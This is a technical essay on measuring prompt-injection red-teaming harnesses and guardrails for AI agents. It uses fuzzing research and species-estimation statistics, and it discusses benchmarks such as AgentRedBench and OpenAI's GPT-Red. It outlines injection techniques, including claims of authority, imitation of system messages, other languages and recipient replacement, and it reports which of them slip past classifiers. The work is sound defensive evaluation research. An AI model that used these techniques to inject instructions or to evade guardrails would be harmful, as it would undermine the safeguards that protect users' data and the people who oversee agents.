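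The coverage score counts a technique only when an attack succeeds, whereas a fuzzer's score counts a line of code as soon as it runs, whether or not it causes a crash. The score of 9 techniques out of 34 against Haiku 5.5 came from a harness that tried the whole list, but a harness that tried only nine could get the same score. Someone hardening a guardrail therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the other 25 techniques failed or were never tried.

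The developer therefore needs to record what the harness tried as well as what worked, both at the guardrail and at the end. A second test of the email agent might use 1,000 injections, all known to work on a gullible agent with no guardrail. Someone other than the attacker model has labelled them by technique.

| Technique | Injections tried | Passed the classifier | Attachment sent |
|---|---|---|---|
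| Claim of authority | 900 | 270 | 38 |
| Imitation of a system message | 60 | 3 | 0 |
| Another language | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Encoded text | 0 | – | – |

The ASR is 3.8% of attempts, and technique coverage is one out of four. Both figures point only to claims of authority as a problem. They don't show that three quarters of the injections in other languages passed the classifier and were stopped only by the agent's own resistance. The classifier does seem to recognise imitation system messages, at least as this attacker model writes them. The empty row for encoded text shows that the developer doesn't know how the system handles it, which can't be seen from the ASR. Techniques that nobody has listed are also untested, but they don't appear in the table at all.

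## Starting attacks, and guardrails trained on the tester's output

The harness AutoPI got 31 techniques to work when it started from a list of techniques and 20 when it started from one good seed, with the same models and number of attempts. Fuzzing researchers have measured this dependence on the starting point far more thoroughly. The starting point also matters for defences, because developers train guardrails on the attacks their harnesses find and then often test those guardrails with the same harness.

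### What a fuzzer can reach from its seed

A fuzzer such as AFL makes small edits to files it already has, called seeds. It easily finds inputs that differ from a seed by a byte or two, but rarely those that need several specific bytes at once. A PNG image consists of labelled chunks, and part of a common image library runs only if the file contains a chunk labelled "sRGB". A fuzzer that picked those four bytes at random would be right once in 2^32 tries on average, which takes about 99 days at 500 runs a second. Coverage feedback doesn't help if the program compares all four bytes in one step, because getting three of them right runs no new code. If a seed already contains the chunk, the fuzzer reaches that part of the library on the first run.

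Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues observed this in practice in *Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing* (2021). In 30 trials of 18 hours each, AFL never reached that code from a nearly empty file, but it did so within minutes from collections of real images. They also tested `readelf`, which displays the structure of Linux program files. In ten hours, AFLFast, a variant of AFL, covered less than 1% of `readelf`'s code when it started from a string of arbitrary characters, and about 38% when it started from one valid file.

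A valid seed isn't always better, though. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, compared an empty file with one small valid file. The table gives the median number of crashing inputs after 24 hours. The program `nm` lists the names in a compiled program, FFmpeg converts video, and `cxxfilt` decodes C++ names.

| Program | Fuzzer | Empty seed | One valid seed |
|---|---|---|---|
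| `nm` | AFL | 448 | 23 |
| `nm` | AFLFast | 1,239 | 24 |
| `cxxfilt` | AFL | 540.5 | 572.5 |
| `cxxfilt` | AFLFast | 1,400 | 1,364 |
| FFmpeg | AFL | 382.5 | 102 |
| FFmpeg | AFLFast | 369.5 | 129 |
| FFmpeg | AFL without coverage feedback | 0 | 5,000 |

On `nm`, AFLFast appears nearly three times as good as AFL with the empty seed, but the two are equal with the valid seed. The choice between valid seeds also mattered. In FFmpeg, AFL found about 100 crashes when it started from a video that the researchers generated, and fewer than five when it started from one that they took from a sample library. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) reports that the relative performance of three newer fuzzers also changed significantly with an empty seed.

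The last row of the table is the most relevant to attack harnesses. Without feedback, the fuzzer can't build on partial progress, so it found nothing when it started from an empty file and thousands of crashes when it started from a valid one. A harness also gets little feedback from failed attacks, so it probably depends on its seeds more than AFL does.

Many crashes can come from one bug, so Herrera and colleagues counted bugs instead. They used 33 CPU-years to compare six ways of choosing seeds and found 78 bugs in all. The nearly empty seeds exposed 41 bugs and were fastest, or tied for fastest, on 21 of those, but they were also the most likely to miss a bug altogether. The best general approach was to collect many files and keep a small set that still ran all the same code, which reduced one project's seeds from 62,726 to 145. A harness's developer can't prune seeds this way because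 there is no code coverage to compare, but can at least check whether a hundred example attacks use more than three or four techniques.

On the benchmark Magma, the supplied seeds did best. Herrera and colleagues looked into why and found that, for three bugs in PHP's image code, the seeds included regression tests for those very bugs. The fuzzer triggered all three without modifying the files. A harness can benefit in the same way from a seed written for the benchmark, as AgentDojo's was. Running the seeds unchanged shows how much of the result they account for.

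### The seeds of a harness

A harness without example attacks can start from the attacker's instructions instead. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* that attackers left to find strategies by trial and error tend to end up with a narrow range of successes. Their harness builds the attacker's instructions from harmful requests and tactics written by members of the public, and learns which combinations lead to attacks that are both successful and varied. Its attacks were more successful and more varied than those produced by combining the texts at random. The attacker model writes the attacks in either case, so the gain comes from choosing better starting points.

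AgentRedBench gives its attacker model a definition of the attack type to use, but no example attacks to alter. One type replaces the recipient of a message, another changes the message's contents, and a third puts a link in the agent's reply. In a pilot by Dingeto and Leeney, 15 scenarios needed a second or third attempt. The attacker changed its cover story and type of document in nine and only reworded the attack in four. In the other two, the target never read the injection, so the feedback was useless. Dingeto and Leeney don't claim that the harness discovers new categories of attack during a run.

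In their comparison of retrying with adapting, a single attempt broke 55.2% of the scenarios, and three attempts with adaptation broke 77.1%. Most of the successes therefore needed only what the attacker had at its first attempt.

Some of that comes from the model's own training, which is harder to inspect than a list of seeds. Dingeto and Leeney noticed that the attacks kept reusing surface features such as fake audit entries and official-sounding web addresses. These features may come from the attacker model or from the scenario descriptions, and the texts alone aren't enough to tell which.

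Training a model to attack can strengthen such habits. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports three runs in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other. The attacks succeeded more often, but their diversity fell by 37% to 39%. In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), more than 80% of the attacks had the same opening by the end. This happened whether the defender was learning or frozen, though the learning defender got only brief training each round. The attack examples that the defender learned from also became less varied, with requests framed as hypothetical growing from 16% to 56% of them over the first six rounds.

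### When attacks become training data

Training on successful attacks is a sensible way to improve a defence. When OpenAI's automated attacker finds a new class of injection that works on the Atlas browser agent, the company trains new versions of the agent's model against it, prioritising attacks that currently succeed. It also uses the records of those attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards. A developer can do the same with a guardrail, but must then interpret a lower attack success rate (ASR) carefully.

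Suppose 80% of the injections in the email agent's test pose as the IT department, and the guardrail's classifier lets half of all injections through, whatever they pose as. The developer retrains it on these injections. If it merely learns to block fake IT messages, its bypass rate becomes

(1 − s) × 50%

where s is the share of attacks that pose as the IT department. With s at 80%, that is 10%. A classifier that had become better at recognising injections of every kind could also score 10%. A new attacker who seldom uses the IT department would tell them apart.

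| What the classifier learned | Bypass rate before | Same harness, after | New attacker (s = 5%), after |
|---|---|---|---|
| To block fake IT messages | 50% | 10% | 47.5% |
| To recognise injections in general | 50% | 10% | 10% |

Real training probably produces some of each, and the harness that supplied the training attacks can't measure the proportions.

Software testers call a related effect the pesticide paradox, a name Boris Beizer gave it in his textbook *Software Testing Techniques*. A farmer who keeps spraying one pesticide is left with the insects it doesn't kill. Likewise, a developer who keeps running one set of tests fixes the bugs those tests can find and is left with the others. Eventually every test passes, and the developer can learn little from the results about the bugs that remain.

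A guardrail's developer is in a worse position than a software developer. Retraining a classifier on known attacks may only teach it what those attacks look like, leaving the agent just as easy to fool with a different text. Fixing a software bug usually removes it, so a program that passes its old tests has fewer bugs. Unlike bugs, attackers also adapt, deliberately looking for texts that still work.

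*Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes a defence that marks untrusted text for the model. The researchers first trained it on a bank of attacks from GCG, which optimises a string of characters. The defence learned "to block those attacks rather than the next ones". Attacks found in one round rarely worked in the next, but the success rate of new attacks fell no lower than 28% before rising again. The researchers got better results by training against a faster attacker that generated a new attack at every training step.

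### AgentRedBench and its own guardrail

AgentRedBench contains 215 scenarios across 24 business services such as Gmail and Salesforce. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker, five attempts per scenario and no guardrail, Dingeto and Leeney measured attack success rates from 32% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are shares of scenarios and include partial successes. They are high partly because the benchmark includes only scenarios, from a pool of 1,731, that had already produced at least a partial success against Haiku 4.5. Dingeto and Leeney rely on the ranking of the targets rather than the absolute rates.

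AgentRedGuard, the small classifier that reads what tools return, was trained on the resulting attacks. Its training data contained 660 attacks, written by Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and 3,070 harmless texts. It was then compared with four open guardrails on 110 harmless texts and 133 attacks, which came through four services that were not in its training data.

| Guardrail | Attacks detected | Harmless texts flagged |
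|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 1.5% | 0% |
| ProtectAI's injection classifier | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| AgentRedGuard | 99.2% | 0% |

The open guardrails are unsuitable for this job as they stand, and ProtectAI's guardrail flagged harmless texts more readily than attacks. But none of them had been trained on injections in tool output, while AgentRedGuard had been trained on injections by these same attackers. The table therefore shows the value of suitable training data, but not that AgentRedGuard is generally better at detecting attacks.

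Dingeto and Leeney ran several holdout tests, in which they kept one kind of data out of training and then tested on it.

| Kept out of training | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Four services | 99.2% |
| Attacks by Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% |
| Attacks by GPT-5.4-mini | 85.5% |
| One of the three main attack types at a time | 81.7% to 88.6% |
| Attacks that start in one service and act in another | 88.2% |

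These are good results, and they rule out the classifier having simply memorised its training texts. The services made almost no difference, but the classifier missed far more attacks from GPT-5.4-mini (about 1 in 7) than from the familiar models (1 in 133).

The new attackers also shared much of their setup with the training data. They worked in the same harness, from the same definitions of attack types, and on a sample of the same scenarios, most of them in services that the training data covered. Each scenario names a specific address, token or recipient that a successful attack must produce, so an injection by GPT-5.4-mini can contain the same address as a training text that Haiku wrote for that scenario. Most of the harness's other seeds also stayed the same when the model changed. An attacker with different instructions and goals might get past the classifier more often, but these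 tests can't measure how much more often.

With the guardrail on, ASR on three target models fell from 86–88% to 10–11%, counting only scenarios that an attacker had already broken. The test reused attacks written without the guardrail, so the attacker couldn't adapt to it, and the result applies to attackers who don't know the guardrail is there.

Another of their experiments shows how misleading a held-out score can be. They built a version of the classifier that took the user's request as input along with the tool's output, hoping it would detect mismatches between the two. It caught every attack in the held-out data with no false alarms. But when they paired harmless outputs with requests from the attack scenarios, it flagged 80% of them. The classifier had largely learned which dataset the request came from, and the held-out test didn't reveal this because its data had the same flaw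 as the training data.

### GPT-Red and the model it helped to train

OpenAI has done the same thing on a much larger scale, with the agent's own model as the target instead of a separate guardrail. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which attacker and defender learn from the same contests. Each contest starts with an ordinary task for the defender, a harmful goal for the attacker, and one place where the attacker may put text, such as the body of an email. The attacker tests drafts on the defender, then submits a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by altering something an outsider couldn't reach. The defender then runs with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if its goal is met, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task.

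In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. This is expected, because it gains nothing from finding a second method while the first still works. Wallace and colleagues therefore added many defenders with different strengths. An early version trained against nine frozen defenders learned to tailor its attacks to each one, so the attacks often failed on other models. This shows that attacks varied from one defender to another. A single model in training would see only the attacks on itself, and the researchers' only evidence of how much those vary is their own reading of the attacks.

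OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in 2,000. In a direct injection, the attacker writes a message to the model itself and tries to override instructions of higher priority. The test environments were held out, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker. GPT-Red's own training had already ended, on opponents no newer than GPT-5.5, so it had never trained against GPT-5.6. The 0.05% failure rate shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks very well, but alone it is little evidence of how the model would do against a different attacker.

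Other tests changed more of the conditions. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6.

| Test | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections in held-out environments | GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Attacks and environments kept out of training | Mostly GPT-Red | 11% to just under 50%, depending on the set |
| Indirect injections in scenarios from a public contest | GPT-Red, trying drafts on the model first | Below 4% |
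| Injections from the same contest, replayed | People | 0% |

The two rows aren't comparable, although the second looks alarming beside the first. The second covers indirect injections, many of which Wallace and colleagues chose because they had worked unusually well. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one collection and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each area, and all of agentic coding, out of training. Some attacks had unreliable labels, so even a perfect model might not resist them all. Still, the model failed on these sets far more often than the 0.05% figure suggests.

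The human attacks are the best evidence of wider robustness, since neither the attackers nor the scenarios came from GPT-Red's training. But people wrote them for older models and didn't revise them for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also did better than GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust, a set of attacks from an online game that predates GPT-Red. Its largest reported gain was on injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, where resistance rose from 5.2% to 95.9%. An early version of GPT-Red had specialised in that attack, so the gain would be large even if GPT-5.6 had only learned to resist that attack.

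Together, the results make it very likely that GPT-5.6 learned to resist more than the kinds of attacks GPT-Red tends to produce. How much more is uncertain, and training a new attacker against the finished model would give a better estimate.

### How far protection spreads

Other experiments suggest that training protects well against similar attacks but unevenly against others. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) reports on a model trained on four families of attack. On three held-out families that, like the training attacks, used plain sentences, ASR fell from 33.4% to 3.4%. On two others, which used unusual characters or flooded the input, it fell only from 25.4% to 20.2%. Results also varied among models trained on a single family. One became 5.8 percentage points better at resisting its own family but 6.2 points worse at resisting the held-out flooding attacks, while another improved on the same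 flooding attacks by 7.7 points. A developer who trains on whichever attacks the harness happens to find could therefore make a model either more or less resistant to other kinds of attack.

Some holdouts give much better results. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left out one of four attack families at a time, and its detector still caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average. However, all four families are meant to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, so the detector may need to recognise only that aim.

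*Adversarial Déjà Vu* analyses 32 papers on jailbreaks and concludes that new attacks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. Training on varied combinations of those skills made models considerably more robust to unseen attacks. If the same is true of injections, a guardrail could prepare for many future attacks by training on enough of the basic techniques. A harness that keeps using only three of them would produce poor training data, however many successful attacks it found.

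### Separating attacker, technique and environment

To find out what a guardrail has learned, a developer needs to change one thing about the attacks at a time. Rewording them is the easiest change and the least informative. *TRACER* (2026), for example, tested a defence on new paraphrases of the attack families used in training, and rightly limits its conclusion to "known or family-matched attacks".

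*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) changed both the tasks and the attacks between training and testing. It trained a defence on shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks with six fixed kinds of attack, then tested it on banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with six adaptive attack methods. A low ASR on such a demanding test would be impressive, but if the ASR is high, the developer can't tell whether the new tasks or the new attack methods caused it.

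For the email agent, the developer could prepare, say, five sets of fresh injections and test the guardrail on each set before and after retraining.

| Attacker | Technique | Environment | Bypass rate before | Bypass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | Familiar | 50% | 2% |
| New | Familiar | Familiar | 40% | 4% |
| Familiar | New | Familiar | 45% | 38% |
| Familiar | Familiar | New | 50% | 5% |
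| New | New | New | 40% | 35% |

This guardrail has learned to recognise certain techniques, whoever uses them and wherever they appear, but has improved little against others. The developer should collect training attacks that use more techniques, since a larger attacker model using the old ones would add little. The "before" column is necessary because a new attacker may be weaker, and its low success rate would then look like an improvement in the guardrail. With 200 independent injections per set, chance could easily explain a fall from 45% to 38%, but not one from 40% to 4%. The developer should also check how much harmless mail the guardrail blocks.

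A new attacker needs different instructions and example attacks as well as a different model, or it will start from the old attacker's seeds. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) offers a useful pattern, in which the target is trained to refuse one method's attacks and then attacked with another method, for every pair of methods. A new technique must not appear in the training data, even as part of a mixed attack. If *Adversarial Déjà Vu* is right, many attacks with new names would fail that condition. A new environment should have different tools and different places to plant text, and the attacker's goals should not reuse the old addresses.

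All five sets consist of attacks written in advance, so the developer also needs an attacker that can respond to the finished guardrail. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two ways of training models against injections. Both greatly reduced the success of held-out attack templates, but one held up better once an attacker had trained directly against each defended model.

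Once a developer retrains a guardrail on its failures in a holdout set, that set becomes part of the training data and is no longer a holdout. For this reason, Dingeto and Leeney keep AgentRedBench's scenarios private and normally return only overall rates. They also set aside about a fifth of the scenarios as a hidden holdout, which they replace with each major version.

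## What it means when the search stops finding new attacks

A harness that runs long enough usually stops finding new kinds of attack. The target may have few weaknesses left, or the harness may be unable to find the rest. AutoPI's two searches levelled off at 20 and 31 techniques against the same target, so 20 can't have been the target's limit. Fuzzing researchers face the same uncertainty when deciding whether to stop a fuzzer, and some have drawn on ecology to address it.

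### Testing as species discovery

An ecologist surveying rainforest insects catches a sample, sorts it into species, and estimates how many species the sample missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing the same way. Each generated input is like one insect, and its species is whatever property the tester cares about, such as the path it takes through the program. The most useful counts for this estimate are f1, the number of species seen exactly once, and f2, the number seen exactly twice. Common species add little to the estimate because almost any sample would include them.

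The Good-Turing estimator, which goes back to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes, gives the chance that the next input belongs to a new species:

f1 / n

where n is the number of inputs so far. To see why, shuffle the inputs and ask whether the last one would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. It would have been new if its species occurs just once in the whole sample, which is true of f1 inputs out of n.

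Chao1 estimates the total number of species from the number observed, S:

S + f1² / (2·f2)

The second term estimates the number of unseen species. If the rare species are all equally rare and each turns up λ times on average, the numbers of species seen zero times, once and twice are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first. If some rare species are much rarer than others, more go unseen than the formula estimates, so Chao1 is a lower bound.

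Böhme ran AFL for a week on a library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once and 70 twice. The chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. The Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370 paths, of which AFL had found 78%. Twelve hours later AFL had found only about 150 more, but the number of paths found only once had dropped to 95, and the estimated share of paths found had risen to 98%. That made it reasonable to stop, though the new estimate of about 5,200 paths in total was too low, since AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

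### Nine techniques in the email agent's test

In another version of the email agent's test, suppose the 40 successes in 1,000 attempts use nine techniques, one per success. Three techniques account for 32 successes, two occur twice each, and four occur once. The chance that the next attempt succeeds with a new technique is then 4/1,000, or 0.4%, and Chao1 gives

9 + 4² / (2 × 2) = 13 techniques

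About one in ten future successes would use a technique the developer hasn't seen, because 4% of attempts succeed and the chance that an attempt succeeds with a new technique is 0.4%. Looking at the 0.4% alone would make the search seem closer to finished than it is.

Both figures are rough. The usual standard error for Good-Turing, √(f1 + 2·f2)/n, is about 0.28 percentage points here, so the true chance could be anywhere from almost zero to about 1%. Chao1 is even more sensitive to single successes. The estimate would be 10.5 instead of 13 if one of the techniques seen once had succeeded a second time, and 21.5 if one of those seen twice had succeeded only once. A single mislabelled success can also create a technique "seen once", so the developer should check the labels of the rare techniques by hand before calculating either figure.

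The estimates also apply only to attacks that this attacker model might write for these scenarios, with this method of choosing attempts. If the attacker model writes only in English, for example, the four undiscovered techniques that Chao1 estimates don't include switching to French. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzers by comparing them to ecological surveys, where a net doesn't catch insects smaller than its mesh and a light trap doesn't attract insects that ignore light.

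An attacker that uses very few techniques can make the search look complete. If the attacker had posed as the IT department in all 40 successes, f1 and the estimated chance of a new technique would both be zero, and the Chao1 estimate of the total number of techniques would be one. A low f1/n is therefore reassuring only if the developer has other evidence that the attacker is versatile.

### When no attempt succeeds

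If every attack fails, there are no successful techniques to count, and both estimators give zero. Böhme's AFL run found no crashes either, but he counted paths as species. Since an undiscovered crash would lie on an undiscovered path, the chance of a new path is an upper bound on the chance of a new crash. A harness could do something similar by recording which check stopped each injection and how far the injection got. But many guardrails return only "blocked", so the developer can only count failures.

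That number still gives a bound. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Suppose the developer retrains the guardrail, repeats the 1,000 attempts, and all of them fail. The upper bound on the success rate is then 0.3% per attempt, averaged over the 50 scenarios. An attacker who also makes 1,000 attempts, each with a 0.3% chance of success, would succeed at least once with 95% probability. However large the test, a run of failed attempts can't rule out this risk from an attacker who makes as many attempts as the test did. The average can also hide one bad scenario. If no attack could succeed in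 49 scenarios and 14% of attacks succeeded in the fiftieth, all 20 attempts on that scenario would still fail in about one test in twenty.

Anthropic reported no successes in 720 attempts against Claude Code in auto mode, which gives an upper bound of 0.42% on the attack success rate. The measured success rate with auto mode off was 0.09%. At that rate, 720 attempts would have about an even chance of producing no successes even without a guardrail.

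Even the 0.42% bound assumes that all 720 attempts were independent. If the ten tries at each scenario always had the same outcome, the test would amount to 72 independent attempts, and the bound would be about 4%. The correct bound is probably between the two.

### Adaptive searches and false peaks

Good-Turing, Chao1 and the 3/n bound treat attempts as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Fuzzers that learn from feedback break this assumption, as Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) note. AFL, for example, keeps altering the inputs that reached new code, which makes the neighbouring code easier to reach.

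The chance of finding a particular bug can therefore rise during a run. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) report that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzers substantially understate residual risk, the chance that a fuzzer that has found no errors would find one if it kept going. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need a run orders of magnitude longer to bring the real risk down to that level. Böhme and colleagues recommend using the chance of new coverage as an upper bound on the risk, and developed estimators that account for adaptation.

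Böhme's earlier experiments show what can go wrong. He ran AFL ten times, for 100 hours each, on six programs. In one run on the JPEG library, the number of paths seemed to have settled at about 2,000, then jumped to about 2,500 after about 65 hours. On the encryption library OpenSSL, the average estimated share of paths found fell from 93% after 48 hours to 89% after 100 hours, even though AFL had found more paths in that time.

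A harness that reuses its successes can also distort the estimates. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 more attempts, and the harness uses them all to rewrite the nine techniques that already work. Each rare technique soon succeeds several more times, so f1 falls to zero and Chao1 falls from 13 to 9. The extra attempts provide no information about the other four techniques, because they only repeat known ones. To use these estimators properly, the developer needs a separate batch of attempts with fixed instructions and no feedback between attempts.

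Even without adaptation, the estimators can fail if many species are very rare. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) tested seven estimators of how much code a fuzzer could eventually reach. They ran the fuzzer AFL++ on six programs, with 30 week-long runs per program, and counted the basic blocks (stretches of code without a branch) that it reached. The table compares the average estimates after one day with what the fuzzer had reached by the end of the week.

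| Program | Covered after a day | Seven estimates of the total | Covered after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362 to 17,237 | 22,555 |
| FreeType | 6,294 | 6,439 to 7,068 | 7,204 |
| JasPer | 3,959 | 4,004 to 4,517 | 4,584 |
| `readelf` | 2,716 | 2,782 to 3,105 | 3,056 |
| JsonCpp | 1,113 | all 1,113 | 1,124 |
| `gif2png` | 486 | all 486 | 506 |

On five of the six programs, the fuzzer passed all seven estimates within the week. Liyanage and colleagues call these estimates "false peaks", after the lower rises that climbers mistake for the summit. On JsonCpp, all seven estimates of the total were 1,095 after three hours, exactly what the fuzzer had covered by then.

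To check whether adaptation caused the false peaks, they drew simulated inputs independently from the recorded frequencies of each block, so that the true total was known. The false peaks still appeared. Until the simulated run was within about a factor of ten of the length needed to cover everything, the estimates contained almost no information about the total. Most of the estimators did much better on five tiny programs that a fuzzer can cover completely, with average errors within 15% after an initial period. So the estimators work once the search is nearly finished, but a developer can't easily tell when that is.

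### Curves that only look flat

A discovery curve can also look flat because of the scale of its time axis. Liyanage and colleagues plotted week-long runs by 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, which took more than a century of processor time in total. When they plotted time on an ordinary linear scale, coverage always seemed to approach a limit. When they used a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the time by ten, only one program showed a limit, and coverage for most of the others rose in a straight line.

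A straight line on this scale means each tenfold increase in time yields about the same amount of new coverage. Suppose a fuzzer finds 100 new branches for every tenfold increase. It will find 100 between hours 100 and 1,000, even though it finds fewer than five between hours 90 and 100 and appears to be finished.

Liyanage and colleagues connect this pattern to an empirical law, proposed by Böhme and Falk in 2020, that the computing needed grows exponentially with the number of new discoveries. In the example, finding 100 more branches takes nine times as much computing as the fuzzer has used so far, and finding 200 more takes 99 times as much. Adding machines is therefore a poor way to find new things, though it finds the same things sooner.

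If harnesses behave similarly, finding no new techniques in the last few hundred attempts of a test is weak evidence that the search is complete. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts is comparable to going from 100 to 1,000. The developer can at least plot techniques found against the logarithm of the number of attempts, which requires no further testing.

Progress can also level off across a whole field. *A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026) used 645,000 CPU-hours to measure how much AFL++'s code coverage has improved over the years. Some techniques brought isolated gains, but overall progress in reaching new program behaviour had largely stalled. Two other fuzzers, LibAFL and Fuzzilli, showed the same plateau. Research continued, however. Of 405 papers published between 2018 and 2024, the review found 60 that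 extended AFL or AFL++, but few of their ideas made it into practice.

The plateau might mean that fuzzers now reach most of what they can reach in these programs, or that all three share a limitation. The fuzzers' agreement doesn't show which is true, because their designs have so much in common. Three harnesses built on the same attacker model are likely to stop finding new attacks at about the same time too.

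### What the generator has yet to produce

Harnesses that train on their own successes raise a further problem. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses systems that generate candidates, check them, store those that pass and retrain on them. Its examples are mathematical proofs, molecules and scientific hypotheses, but an attacker model that learns from successful attacks follows the same loop.

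They point out that Good-Turing, applied to one batch, estimates the chance that the next output will differ from everything in that batch. The chance that it will be a genuine discovery, missing from the whole archive of earlier finds, can be higher or lower. Suppose four techniques succeed once each in a batch of 1,000 attempts, but the developer found all four last month. Good-Turing gives 0.4%, though nothing in the batch was new. In another batch of 1,000, the only technique that succeeds is missing from the archive, and it succeeds 30 times. Good-Turing gives zero, though 3% of the attempts produced something new.

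The developer can easily calculate the more useful figure, which is the share of attempts in a fresh batch that succeed with a technique missing from the archive. But this share still reflects only what the current generator tends to write. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that if retraining never widens the range of what a generator can produce, the system never finds anything outside that range. A language model can in principle write any text, so for a harness the practical limit is what the attacker model is likely to write within the budget. Any number of weaknesses may exist beyond that limit without affecting either figure.

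Training can also stop the search from finding attacks that it could have found at first. *NOVA* models each round of retraining as multiplying the advantage of rewarded outputs over the rest. Suppose an undiscovered technique has a 5% chance of appearing in the first round, and that chance halves each round until it is found. The chances over all rounds add up to no more than 10%, so the harness has at least a 90% chance of never finding the technique.

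Avestimehr and colleagues prove that tying each new generator to a fixed original one prevents this, because every output the original could produce then keeps some minimum probability. A harness can get a similar guarantee by reserving a share of its attempts for the attacker model as it was before training. Neither method adds attacks that the original attacker would never have written.

An imperfect judge can also keep the discovery curve rising after real discovery has almost stopped, if false successes get labels of their own. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly accepts 1% of failed attacks. If 0.4% of attempts succeed with a new technique and 96% fail, the harness records between two and three false successes for every new technique it finds. When the chance of a new technique falls to 0.04%, it records about 27 false successes for each one.

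*NOVA* also gives a law under which the number of attempts needed grows more slowly than under the exponential one. If the jth most likely find has a probability proportional to j^(−α), with α above 1, then making D different finds takes on the order of D^α attempts. With α = 2, finding twice as many techniques takes four times as many attempts. Nobody knows which law, if either, fits attacks on guardrails. But under both, each new technique takes more attempts than the last, so a falling rate of discovery is normal long before the search is complete.

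### Forecasting success from the number of attempts

A developer may care less about undiscovered techniques than about how many scenarios an attacker with a larger budget would break. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues, who introduced the Best-of-N attack, found that its success rate followed a power law,

−ln(ASR@N) ≈ C·N^(−a)

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, which a tester can fit to small numbers of attempts and extend to large ones. But its slope varies greatly with the attacker, target and judge, so testers have to measure it for each combination.

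Feng and colleagues explained this pattern with their assumption that requests vary in difficulty according to a Beta distribution. Their best estimator starts from the success rate measured at n attempts per request and extends it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^a

If 60% of requests break within 100 attempts and a is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. The forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 points on average, but in the worst of the 12 combinations the forecast was 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. The simpler baseline did much worse because it assumed each request's observed success rate was its true rate, so it treated a request as unbreakable if 100 attempts had failed to break it. The estimator's average error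 rose to 2.9 points when it had only 40 requests to learn from. Feng and colleagues also forecast how many attempts an attacker would need to break 95% of requests. From 200 attempts, they predicted 466 in a case where the true number was 484, and 382 in another where it was 320.

These forecasts are good, but most of them are for weak targets. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the true success rate at 1,000 attempts was above 85%. The main forecasts also reach only ten times the number of attempts measured, though forecasting from 50 attempts to 1,000 gave an average error of 2.3 points. The fitted curve applies only to the mix of requests, attacker, target and judge that produced it.

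The email agent is harder to forecast. A Beta distribution that matches the original test, where 4% of attempts succeeded and 10% of scenarios were broken, has an a of about 0.022 and predicts that 17% of scenarios would be broken at 1,000 attempts. But the true figure could be 10% or 67%, depending on whether the 45 unbroken scenarios are completely safe or only very hard to break. The forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

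The shape can also change with the strength of the attack. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, measured success against Llama and OLMo chat models, with and without optimised text added to the harmful request. (They call this "prompt injection", but the text is part of the user's own message, not planted in something an agent reads.) Without the added text, or with a weak attack, success followed a power law. With a strong attack, it followed

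ASR@N ≈ 1 − C·N^(−a)·e^(−μN)

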